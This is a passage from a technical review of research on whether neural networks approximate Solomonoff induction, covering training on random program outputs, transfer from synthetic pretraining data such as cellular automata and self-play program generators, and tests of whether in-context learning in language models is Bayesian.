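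### Variable-order Markov sources

The researchers first tested the networks on variable-order Markov sources, the binary sources for which context-tree weighting (CTW) is the exact Bayesian mixture. Such a source might have one bias after a 0, a second after 01 and a third after 11. To create a source, the researchers started with a single context and flipped a coin to decide whether to split it in two by looking one symbol further back. They did the same for each new context, down to a depth of 24, and then drew a random bias for each context left unsplit.

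CTW relies on the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts from counts alone. After a zeros and b ones, KT predicts a 1 with probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). At every context, CTW gives half the weight to a single KT code for all the symbols seen there and half to splitting the context further. This recursion averages over all possible trees without listing them.

The large transformer and LSTM matched CTW, and on the example sequence that Grau-Moya and colleagues plot, the transformer's forecasts almost coincide with CTW's. Bigger networks did better in every architecture, and the plain RNN and the Tape-RNN did worst. Average regret ranged from roughly 8 to 18 bits. Always forecasting 50 percent would give an average regret of about 113 bits on coins with biases drawn in the same way, so even the weaker networks had learned most of what there was to learn.

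The class of sources is narrow, however. Half of the sampled sources have no branches, which makes them biased coins, and another eighth depend only on the previous symbol. CTW is universal only for sources with limited memory. For example, a very short program can generate a sequence in which each 1 is followed by a run of zeros one longer than the run before. But once the runs pass 24 zeros, the last 24 symbols are no longer enough to determine when the next 1 is due.

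The team also chose the large size by enlarging the LSTM and the transformer until they fitted this kind of data well. The match therefore shows that a network with under five million weights can be large enough for this kind of data, but it gives no reason to expect the same size to be enough for a richer class of sources.

### Fifteen tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks computational problems by the memory they require. From lowest to highest, its levels require a fixed number of states, a stack, a tape of limited length and an unlimited tape. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues assembled 15 tasks from the lowest three levels, including checking whether a string has an even number of a given letter, reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting digits. Here a single network had to learn all 15 tasks, whereas each network in the earlier work learned only one.

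Each sequence contained questions and answers from one task, and the score counted only the answers, because the questions were mostly random. On 400 test sequences per task, larger models were more accurate in all five architectures, and the large transformer was clearly the most accurate. The team takes this as a sign that the networks have some capacity for algorithmic reasoning. None of the tasks comes from the top level of the hierarchy, which any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction would have to reach.

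### Predicting the outputs of programs

The main test used 6,000 outputs of random BrainPhoque programs. Because the programs are deterministic, a predictor that knew the program would have zero log loss, so a network's regret equals its log loss. Larger networks again did better, and average accuracy was high enough that the appendix plots it on a scale from 90 to 100 percent.

High accuracy is easier to reach here than it sounds, because most of the score comes from spotting repetition. Only about one sampled program in 5,000 has an irregular output, so a test set of 6,000 would contain about one.

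Nobody can compute M's loss on these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on it. They took the program behind each output, removed pairs of instructions that cancel out, unnecessary brackets and anything that first ran after the last print, and counted log2 7 bits for each remaining instruction. By dominance, M's loss can't be higher than this total. All the networks had a lower average loss than the bound, which the team calls non-trivial because the bound uses the program and the networks never see it.

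M isn't given the program either, yet it is guaranteed to stay within the bound, so the result is weaker than it may appear. On data drawn from the mixture, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the mixture. The networks therefore perform somewhere between the mixture and the bound, but we can't tell where from this experiment.

The 14-instruction program shows how loose the bound can be. Even after the shortening procedure, its first two instructions do nothing useful. Without them, the program is `--.+[.-..]-.`, which prints the same 50 symbols and takes 33.7 bits instead of 39.3. M also adds up the weights of all the other programs with this output, which lowers its loss further. The team acknowledges that the bound is loose and says that a much better one would take far more computation.

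The networks' losses also rose with the length of the underlying program. Solomonoff induction would show this pattern, but so would many other predictors, since longer programs tend to print outputs that are harder to predict by any method. Zenil and colleagues make a related objection to compression tests. Any capable predictor exploits visible regularities, so a low loss is necessary for Solomonoff induction but doesn't establish that a model weights programs by 2^-L. The objection is weaker here than for ordinary text, because programs appear in the BrainPhoque data in nearly those proportions and the ideal network would reproduce them. No one has yet measured whether the trained networks came close to that ideal.

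### Transfer to other data

If training on the outputs of random programs teaches general prediction skills, the networks should do well on data they never trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this by giving the trained networks the 15 Chomsky tasks without further training. The transformers' accuracy improved most, but the team describes the gain as small, and no network's average accuracy rose above about 60 percent.

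The baseline predictor gave all 17 symbols equal probability, so it is easy to beat. Several tasks have only two possible answers, which appear repeatedly in the sequence. A network that learned only which symbols follow a question could get about half of those answers right, while guessing among all the symbols would get one in 17. The improvement may include some algorithmic skill, but this comparison can't separate that from counting symbols.

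For the variable-order Markov sources, the team retrained LSTMs and transformers on a version of BrainPhoque with two symbols. Both then predicted the Markov data better than the uniform baseline, and the LSTMs did better than the transformers. The same problem is worse here because half of these sources are coins, so a KT code with no knowledge of programs or contexts would also beat the baseline easily. A better control would have been a network trained on equally varied data from a much weaker machine. If that network transferred just as well, the universality of the generator would not explain the gain.

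### Longer sequences

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers of every size deteriorated rapidly after step 256, the length of the training sequences. This happened on all three kinds of data, not just the Markov sources, and the transformers' regret was often ten times that of the other architectures.

The researchers mainly blame the transformers' positional encodings, the numbers that mark each symbol's place in the input. LSTMs, which don't use them, performed best.

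This failure is strong evidence against the view that the networks approximate M. The output of a program that prints the same pattern forever is among the easiest for Solomonoff induction to predict, and it is no harder to predict at symbol 300 than at symbol 200. What the transformers learned did not carry over to longer outputs, even from the machine that had produced their training data.

### Stated limits and later work

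Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction, because their evidence is empirical and an exact match would take infinite time. They list two open problems: how to generate universal data that is also relevant and efficient to train on, and how to find universal architectures that are easy to train. They also note that human text has an advantage over random programs, which rarely produce anything like the tasks people care about.

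Depth is another obstacle. The simplest way to imitate a program that runs for s steps would take a network with s layers, and the large transformer has six. Networks can sometimes learn shortcuts that need far fewer layers, and writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation. The paper doesn't test how many BrainPhoque programs allow such shortcuts.

In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues use Theorem 9 to argue that the approach may extend to language models. They suggest viewing a large, varied collection of text, code and mathematics as a heavily biased but approximately universal sample of programs. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it requires every program to have some chance of being drawn. They also say that even vast human datasets don't cover the outputs of all computable programs.

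Li and Teng warn that a good average can hide failures on rare sources. This applies to the scores above, nearly all of which are averages over thousands of sampled sequences. Almost every program of more than a few instructions is rare. Other researchers have since applied the method to larger networks and natural data, and tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same kind of program outputs.

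## Whether training on synthetic programs carries over to text, images and sound

If training on random computation teaches a network something universal, the network should also predict natural data it has never seen. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested transfer only to other artificial sequences. Bloem (2025) extended the test to real text and code in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*.

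### Random networks as a source of data

Noise that has passed through a computation contains structure a model can learn from, unlike pure noise. Bloem produces such data with untrained LSTMs that have random weights. Each LSTM reads a sequence from a pool and replaces it with a new one. The pool starts with random characters and with sequences that repeat a single character. Later LSTMs may read what earlier ones wrote, so over time some sequences pass through many different networks.

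Bloem proves that this repetition broadens the mixture. If one of the possible networks copies its input unchanged, the mixture after n + 1 passes dominates the mixture after n. An LSTM can carry out one step of a Turing machine, and random weights have some probability p of producing that LSTM, so the mixture after n + 2 passes dominates the output of a universal machine that runs for n steps on random input. However, the guarantee weakens by log2(1/p) bits with every step, while M has no penalty for running time.

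Bloem trained transformers of four sizes on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters and tested them zero-shot, meaning without training on the test data. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible characters takes 8 bits per character. A stronger baseline was a Markov model, which predicts the next character by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the same window. The transformers clearly beat the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript and the Linux source code, and larger transformers did better on these datasets.

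The Markov model did best on most of the artificial test sources. One source prints six random bits and then the same bits in reverse, so an ideal predictor would average 0.5 bits per character. The transformers never mastered it. Bloem concedes that a truly universal model would easily handle such a task and that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement.

Bloem also trained one of the models further on Wikipedia or Linux code. The pretrained model reached roughly the same final loss as a network that started from random weights, but about a million sequences sooner. This count excludes the 20 million synthetic sequences used in pretraining. Bloem excludes them because one pretrained model can be used for many tasks.

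In another comparison, Bloem replaced the LSTMs with the universal machine from Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments and raised its limits on time, memory and program length by factors of up to 250. The LSTMs still produced better training data for text such as Wikipedia. Bloem suggests this may be because graphics processors run LSTMs efficiently, so they fit more computation into the same time. Alternatively, random LSTMs may be biased towards patterns that resemble natural language, in which case the advantage would have nothing to do with universality.

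### A generator that adapts to the learner

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) go back to programs but train a second network, the generator, to write them. It writes in a relative of BrainPhoque, and a learner predicts the programs' outputs byte by byte. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights. The programs can read random bytes, so the data include random sources as well as deterministic ones.

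In each round, the machine runs new programs from the generator, slightly altered copies of earlier successful programs, and some old programs. The learner takes one training step on the outputs. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs that received a high reward. A penalty keeps the generator close to its starting distribution, which favours short programs as the universal prior does.

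Cowsik and colleagues rejected the obvious choice of reward for the generator, the learner's loss, which would favor outputs that are hard to predict. A program can produce such outputs just by printing random bytes. The learner can never get better at predicting those, so the generator would keep being rewarded for filling the training data with noise.

They instead reward programs that fit what the learner has recently been learning:

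reward = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, which gives how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. θ_now is the list of current weights, and θ_past is the list from halfway through the training so far. P rescales each weight's contribution as the learner's optimiser does.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, the first has risen by 0.2 since the halfway point, the second has stayed the same, and P has no effect. A program that the learner already predicts well has a gradient near (0, 0), so its reward is about 0. Random bytes might produce a gradient of (0, 3), which is unrelated to the learner's progress, so their reward is also 0. If raising the first weight further would improve the predictions for a program, its gradient might be (−3, 0), and its reward would then be 0.6.

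The absolute value complicates this account because it also gives 0.6 to a gradient of (3, 0), where recent training has made the program harder to predict. Removing the absolute value gave slightly better results on text and C code but worse results on the other natural data. The team chose the formula after trying several at small scale, so the intuition only partly explains it.

### Results on natural data

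The team tested the learners zero-shot on several kinds of natural data, all converted to bytes. For each kind, they fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^-b

to the best loss achieved with computing budget C. E is the loss that remains however large the budget becomes, and a larger b means a faster approach to it. The table gives this exponent next to published ones for networks trained directly on similar data. The losses, in bits per byte, come from a separate test of learners with one million weights.

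| Data | Loss, random programs | Loss, shuffled rewards | Loss, self-play | b, self-play | b, direct training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| C code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
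| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 | 0.249 | none found |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

On web text, ten times the computing budget removes about 25 percent of the loss above the floor for self-play, compared with 10 to 20 percent for direct training. Each curve has its own floor, and the self-play floor is higher because the learner has never seen an English word, so the faster improvement doesn't make self-play the better way to learn English. The exponents also depend on how the data is encoded. Two ways of turning the same photographs into bytes gave 0.145 and 0.066.

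The "random programs" column gives the results without a generator, where each instruction is chosen independently at random. This is the fixed universal prior, apart from the limits on time and memory. The DNA data use eight symbols, so guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 3 bits. The learner trained on random programs did no better. In the full scaling experiments, its loss also fell much more slowly as the budget grew.

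To see why, Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from this prior and searched the outputs for five kinds of number sequence. They found 1,526 arithmetic sequences but no geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci-like ones. The generator had produced all five kinds by round 512 of self-play. One of its programs was

`+[.L>]`

where `L` is a shortcut that empties a cell and adds three times its value to the next one. The program prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, starting again from 0 after 255. There are 18 instructions and an end marker to choose from at each step, so random sampling writes this program about once in 19^7, or 894 million, attempts. Other programs print geometric sequences too, but evidently they are also too rare to turn up often in training.

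The self-play learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. With enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing strings, tracking items added to and removed from a stack, and looking up pairs in a list. It also learned to find the largest or smallest of several bytes and to add two bytes. It got the lower half of the answer's bits right after about four examples of addition, and the upper half after about eight. The network trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of learning any of these tasks.

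The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. For the "shuffled rewards" column, the team gave each program's reward to another program picked at random. This harmed performance but kept about three quarters of the gain over random programs on web text, and over a third on photographs. The gain that remained probably comes from the archive that supplies programs for alteration. The archive groups programs by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, and draws evenly from the groups, so it keeps supplying complicated programs whatever their reward.

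A narrower source of training data also worked better than the universal one for language. The team trained other networks on strings from random grammars, each a small set of rules for building strings out of nested parts. These networks predicted text and code better than the self-play learner did, but the self-play learner did much better on images, music and audio, and on most of the in-context tasks.

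All of these models had fewer than 25 million weights and a context of 4,096 bytes. None was trained on natural data, but the team used the average loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The self-play learner therefore benefited somewhat from natural data, although the fixed prior had the same advantage.

### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting, turns up in many kinds of data. Contingent information, such as the spelling of English words, belongs to one particular source. Their formula for the loss treats the two as separate resources:

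L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of weights, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure. Self-play adds only to D_u. If D_u is proportional to T^η after T steps of training, the last term falls as 1/T^(γη), a power law like the observed curves.

Training on D tokens of natural text increases both resources. If D_c grows as D^ν and D_u as D^μ, the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, so the measured exponent is roughly the smaller of βν and γμ. In self-play, the measured exponent is γη. Because the two measured exponents are similar, the team cautiously suggests that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

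That step assumes that universal structure accumulates at a similar rate in both kinds of training and that it is the bottleneck in natural text. The experiments test neither assumption. They don't measure D_c or D_u, and the cause of a curve can't be inferred from its fit to a power law. The formula also breaks down when there is no natural data, which is the case at issue. D_c is then zero and its term is infinite, so the team replaces the term with a constant.

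Solomonoff induction doesn't need this division. The shortest program that prints an encyclopedia contains both grammar and facts, and every bit counts equally toward its length. The division is a hypothesis about which bits a network could learn elsewhere, and the obvious way to test it is to train on synthetic data first and natural data afterwards. Cowsik and colleagues did this with a model of 24.4 million weights. After self-play, it needed about 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. Its lead in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training.

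### Cellular automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, ran this kind of test on models with up to 3 billion weights. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which the same rule updates every cell based on its neighbours. Here the grid is 12 by 12, each cell has one of ten values, and the rule is a small random neural network. Every training sequence uses a new rule, so the model has to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

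The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of automata data and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. They report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the log loss per token. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, training on automata first reduced perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82, an improvement of 5.7 percent, or about 0.085 bits per token. Across most of the experiments the gain was between 4 and 6 percent, and models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the automata data also gave better results than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text.

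The type of automaton affected the results. Lee and colleagues sorted the sequences by how far the compression program gzip could shrink them. The least compressible sequences gave the best results on web text, while code benefited most from sequences that gzip reduced to 30 to 40 percent of their size. Gzip reduced the code itself to 32 percent of its size and the web text to between 60 and 70 percent. As the amount of data grew, automata with two cell values kept improving the models, while the benefit from those with ten or fifteen values levelled off. The ability of some cellular automata to imitate any computer would not explain why the best settings vary with the target data.

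*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the size of the benefit from training on automata. Stern and colleagues first reproduced the benefit, a 5.4 percent reduction in perplexity. Then they made the random starting values of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, much smaller. Both models improved, but the one without automata training improved more, which closed the gap. Lee and colleagues had shown that copying only basic statistics of the automata-trained weights into a new network brought almost no benefit. That ruled out a simpler version of this concern, but they hadn't tried better starting values for the baseline.

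With this correction, Stern and colleagues still found gains when they added synthetic training to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but none at 1 billion. When the synthetic stage shared a fixed computing budget with text, it never beat using the whole budget for text, even when that meant training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. Models also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once text training began.

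Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results at larger scale in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They first trained models on synthetic tasks, including sequences of interleaved brackets, and then on up to 100 billion tokens of text. The brackets raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and text, and still helped at 7 billion weights. Only the synthetic tasks that made models better at retrieving distant parts of the input led to gains. Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not examine the starting weights, and that they claim better benchmark scores rather than lower loss on text.

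### Data built to resemble language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) designed the synthetic data in *Learning to Learn a Language* with natural language in mind. Each training sequence comes from a new random system of 8 to 32 nodes. Each node holds a number between −1 and 1 and updates it from the values of a few other nodes, using a random formula and a little noise. Some nodes change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over long distances. At each step, the signs of eight nodes supply the eight bits of the next byte. Any other nodes act as hidden memory.

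They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion of these bytes, with contexts of up to a million bytes. They then tested it, with its weights frozen, on Wikipedia in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 by the end of a million bytes, depending on the language. The same model compressed source code, molecules, proteins, DNA, music and speech better than gzip and the stronger compressor PPMd. It compressed source code to 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd.

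This is strong evidence that a model with no text in its training data can learn a good deal about language from its context alone. It is weaker evidence for universality, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe their prior as targeted at a domain, unlike Grau-Moya and colleagues' random programs, and they chose its training settings by how well the model transferred to natural language.

Sequences with short programs show how far the model is from Solomonoff induction. After a million binary digits of π, the model still lost 1 bit per digit, the same as guessing. A short program prints those digits, so M's total loss on them is small. The model did better on a sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, losing 0.28 bits per symbol near one million. Predicting only from how common primes are at that size gives a loss of 0.37. Ruling out even numbers above 2 would reduce this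 to about 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would reduce it to about 0.25. The model could therefore have reached its score by learning only some simple periodic patterns. It predicted another sequence with a simple rule, the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, very well, losing 0.04 bits per symbol.

### Universality or well-chosen structure

The two explanations are compatible in principle. If we ignore its limits on program length and running time, the self-play generator could count as a search for a better reference machine in the sense of Grau-Moya and colleagues' Theorem 9. Its data would then remain universal while becoming more useful.

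In practice, though, a universal source has done badly without further guidance. Random LSTMs gave better training data for text than random programs did, and random grammars beat even the self-play generator on text and code. Small changes in structure can also matter. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) took a model trained on bracket sequences and adapted part of it to simple English stories. Adding one further pattern to the brackets lowered the loss on English from 2.4 to 2.0 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although training on English from scratch gave 1.2.

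Most of the gains so far seem to come from data in which useful patterns, such as copying, nesting and long-range repetition, are common, which fits Li and Teng's results on rare sources. The best evidence that universality helps is the breadth of the self-play results, because the grammars that did so well on text were much less useful for images and sound. But every version of the self-play experiment used the same universal language. Running the same generator and reward with a language that cannot express every program would show whether universality itself contributed anything.

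## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

Networks trained on artificial sources can come close to an exact Bayesian mixture. Several researchers have proposed that ordinary language models do something similar when they infer what kind of source produced a prompt and continue it accordingly. This would explain in-context learning, because the examples in a prompt are evidence about the task.

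### Documents with hidden concepts

The idea comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model of text, every document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name, and an occupation often follows the nationality. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening words. It can then do the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". Its forecast is

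p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(concept | prompt) × p(output | concept, prompt)

As the examples shift the posterior towards the biography concept, "Polish" becomes the likeliest output.

Prompts don't look like documents. After "German", a real biography would go on to an occupation, not to "Mahatma Gandhi". These improbable joins between examples could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues represent each concept as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely. They prove that, with enough examples, the most likely output is the right one if each example carries more information about the concept than a join can remove. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 bits on average, and a join removes at most 1 bit. The odds in favour of the right concept then grow at least fourfold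 with each typical example, and after ten examples they exceed a million to one. Longer examples help because every word is evidence about the concept.

The theorem assumes that the network has learned the distribution of documents exactly. To see what real networks do, the team generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts and trained networks on them. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, a 12-layer transformer 81 percent and an LSTM 96 percent. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept, or when the transitions between tokens were random. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five, as expected of a Bayesian mixture of only those five.

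The LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer's, so loss on documents is a poor predictor of accuracy on prompts. A likely reason is that prompts are improbable under the training distribution and, like rare sources, contribute little to the average loss.

Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this change may be consistent with Bayesian inference, because the state of a hidden Markov model carries over from one example to the next, so even the exact mixture's predictions can depend on the order.

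### How many training tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a network can succeed on unseen concepts if it trains on enough different tasks. If no network could do this, in-context learning would be little more than retrieval.

Each task is a linear regression defined by eight coefficients. The network sees up to 16 examples, each made of eight input numbers and a target, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. All the training sequences come from a fixed set of M tasks, while the test also includes new tasks whose coefficients come from the same bell curve as those of the training tasks.

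The team compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the M training tasks. The generalising predictor's prior covers all possible coefficients, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the data while keeping the coefficients small. For example, suppose each task has a single coefficient, its slope. If the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3 and a new task has slope 2.6, then given enough examples, the memorising predictor settles on 3 and the generalising predictor approaches 2.6.

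The memorising predictor has the lowest training loss because it is the exact mixture over the training sources. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched this predictor, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The main network had a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. More data from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

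Lack of repetition doesn't explain this. At the standard settings the network trained on 128 million sequences, so with 2^14 tasks it saw each task about 7,800 times. Bigger networks had higher thresholds and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered them, which suggests that limits on the network encouraged it to generalise.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the mixture over the training tasks. The network did not minimise its training loss, and this made it more general. The mixture argument alone therefore can't explain how the network handled new tasks in this experiment. The explanation must also include something about the network or how it was trained.

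### Training as a shift between strategies

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers such an explanation. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from urns, each with D training tasks. In the urn setting, the memorising predictor infers which of the D known urns is in use. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count. In all three settings, networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first generalised and later memorised.

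The team treats training itself as Bayesian inference over the two strategies. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, and the log odds in favour of memorising are

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which the team estimates by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has a lower loss, but it must store all D tasks, so K_M grows with D. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the difference in loss matters more and the network starts to memorise.

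The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to a sample of the network's forecasts. With only these three constants for checkpoints from 11 training runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs well. Its averages across 72 sets of results were an R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that doubling the number of tasks would more than double the time before a network switched to memorising.

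Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues on two points. They found that networks drift slowly towards memorising even when there are many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect how long training lasted. They also reject the label "non-Bayesian", because the generalising predictor is exactly Bayesian for the distribution that supplied the tasks. They are right about the label, but any predictor is Bayesian under a prior that puts all its weight on that predictor, so "Bayesian" is a weak description unless somebody specifies the prior.

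### Tests that work for any prior

We can avoid choosing a prior by testing for a property that a whole class of Bayesian predictors shares. For example, the order of a coin's tosses carries no information about its bias. A predictor is exchangeable if the probability it assigns to a whole sequence doesn't depend on the order of the symbols. By de Finetti's theorem, the exchangeable predictors of infinite sequences are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over sources that draw each symbol independently from the same distribution.

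Exchangeability implies the martingale property. Given the data so far, the forecast for any later symbol, averaged over the predictor's own forecasts of the symbols in between, must equal the forecast for the next symbol. The two coins from the second section, which land heads 90 percent and 10 percent of the time, illustrate this. After one head, the mixture forecasts heads with probability 0.82. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 0.89, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82, which matches the forecast before the toss. If a predictor fails this test, its forecasts shift on average when it is given symbols sampled from its own predictions.

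Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed the models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

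Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but acknowledged that long continuations are a harsh test of an approximation. A model with a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step will do so at least once in 22 percent of 25-step continuations and 63 percent of 100-step ones. The failures on short continuations are therefore the stronger evidence. The study's models are old now, but newer ones fail too.

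In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer each of several multiple-choice questions many times in a row, with the model's own earlier answers in view. In a Llama example they plot, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and further training on a loss that penalises drift also reduced it.

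A forecast can be steady but inaccurate. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama's settled forecasts were right 50 percent of the time without the starting answers, compared with 78 percent when the researchers asked each question once. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient. A program that ignored the question and repeated its earlier answers in proportion to how often it had given them would also have the property.

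### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give the main defence of the Bayesian account in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the failures rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that the important quantity is the extra log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.4 for another. The extra loss is only about 0.03 bits per symbol, and averaging the model's forecasts over both orders removes it. In general, the expected excess loss for a single order equals the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a penalty for not averaging.

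The team tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using the KT code as the Bayesian reference. After 256 coin tosses, the models' excess losses on the next toss were 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively. When there were four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures include a small adjustment that prevents infinite losses.

These numbers are small in absolute terms but large compared with what is left to learn. After 256 tosses, the KT code uses only about 0.003 bits per toss more than a predictor that knows the coin's bias. The smaller Qwen model's excess over the KT code is about seven times that. The penalty for order also varies with the task. On factual questions with several passages of evidence, averaging over orders saved Qwen2.5 7B 0.15 bits per token but Llama 3.1 8B only 0.014.

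Chlon and colleagues trace much of the problem to the transformer's positional encodings. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, without retraining the model, the variance of its forecasts across orders fell by a factor of 21, although its loss rose slightly. They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Order had no measurable effect on the networks without positional encodings, but this was guaranteed by a design in which order could matter only through the encodings. The networks with encodings are more informative. Their excess loss averaged about 0.002 bits per toss and was between 0.005 and 0.01 bits for the worst order tested.

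### Attention and Bayesian updating

Other work is about how a transformer could carry out Bayesian updating. Attention gives each position a query, a key and a value vector. To update position i, the model takes the dot product of the position's query q_i with the key k_j of each visible position j. It divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, and applies softmax to get weights. The output is the weighted average of the values.

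Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out when these weights are exact posterior probabilities. Suppose one unknown position j is the source of the information that position i needs, and the query is a noisy copy of that position's key, with Gaussian noise of variance √d in each entry. The log likelihood of source j is then

−|q_i − k_j|² / (2√d) = q_i·k_j/√d − |k_j|²/(2√d) − |q_i|²/(2√d)

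up to a constant. The last term is the same for every source, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. If all the keys have the same length and every source is equally likely in advance, the middle term cancels too, and the posterior is exactly the softmax of q_i·k_j/√d. If the keys have different lengths, a prior that favours longer keys by just the right amount removes the middle term. If each value is also the expected information from its source, then the output of attention is a posterior mean.

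A suitable prior exists for any set of keys, so the attention weights in every standard attention layer can be interpreted this way, even if the layer's parameters are random. The interpretation therefore can't be evidence that training has taught a model to reason in a Bayesian way. It also differs from Solomonoff induction in that its hypotheses are positions in the context rather than programs that could have produced the whole sequence.

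Chedid points out that a correct posterior mean doesn't guarantee good predictions. A Bayesian mixture averages forecasts, but attention averages values, and later layers turn that average into a forecast. Suppose two sources are equally likely, with values −1 and 1, and the later layers square their input. The network then outputs 0, the square of the average, whereas the mixture gives 1, the average of the squares. Accurate prediction requires the averaged values to keep all the information relevant to the next token, a condition called predictive sufficiency, and the rest of the network to use that information correctly. Chedid splits the excess log loss into one part for each requirement.

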